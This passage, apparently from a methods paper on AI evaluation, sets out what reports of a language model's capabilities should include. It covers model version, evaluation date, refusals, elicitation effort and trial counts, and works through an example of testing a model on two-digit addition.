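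Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and say journals should reject papers that omit the exact model version, the class of models the claim is meant to cover, or, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. A separate specification of the checklist instead makes the version and the evaluation date essential, and they haven't yet reconciled the two sets of requirements. The date seems worth requiring, since a company can change a service without renaming it.

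The checklist covers most of what the performance account requires. Carro and colleagues add a distinction between the criterion for a good answer and the metric that stands in for it. A reader who knows both can tell whether a correct answer could have been marked wrong because of its format. The number of trials matters too, because a score of zero is much weaker evidence after ten trials than after 1,000.

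The other accounts require more from a report. For the latent-trait account, a report should give the result and estimated difficulty of each question, so that readers can see whether failures cluster where the theory predicts. For the conditional account, the report should separate refusals and other non-attempts from failed attempts. None of the 13 headings in the checklist mentions refusals. For the mechanistic account, the report should describe any evidence from inside the network and whether changing the relevant activations changed the answers.

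A claim that a model lacks a capability needs the most detail. The report should list the prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning that the testers tried and the effort they spent on each. If they used fine-tuning, excess description length could indicate how much information it supplied. They should also try the same methods on models known to have the capability and report how often the methods bring it out, since failing to find a capability is weak evidence of its absence if the methods usually miss it when it is present. If the claim is about misuse, the report should specify which people might misuse the model, what resources they have and how many attempts they could make.

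Such a report on addition might record that a particular version of a model, tested in October without tools, attempted 60 randomly chosen two-digit sums with each of five prompts and got none right, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at 4.9% for each prompt. It might also record that fine-tuning on 20 worked sums didn't help, although the same fine-tuning restored addition in nine out of ten models known to be able to add. A reader could then reach a fairly confident verdict on the performance and conditional accounts. The reader would also need the difficulty of the sums for the latent-trait account, and evidence from inside the network for the mechanistic account.
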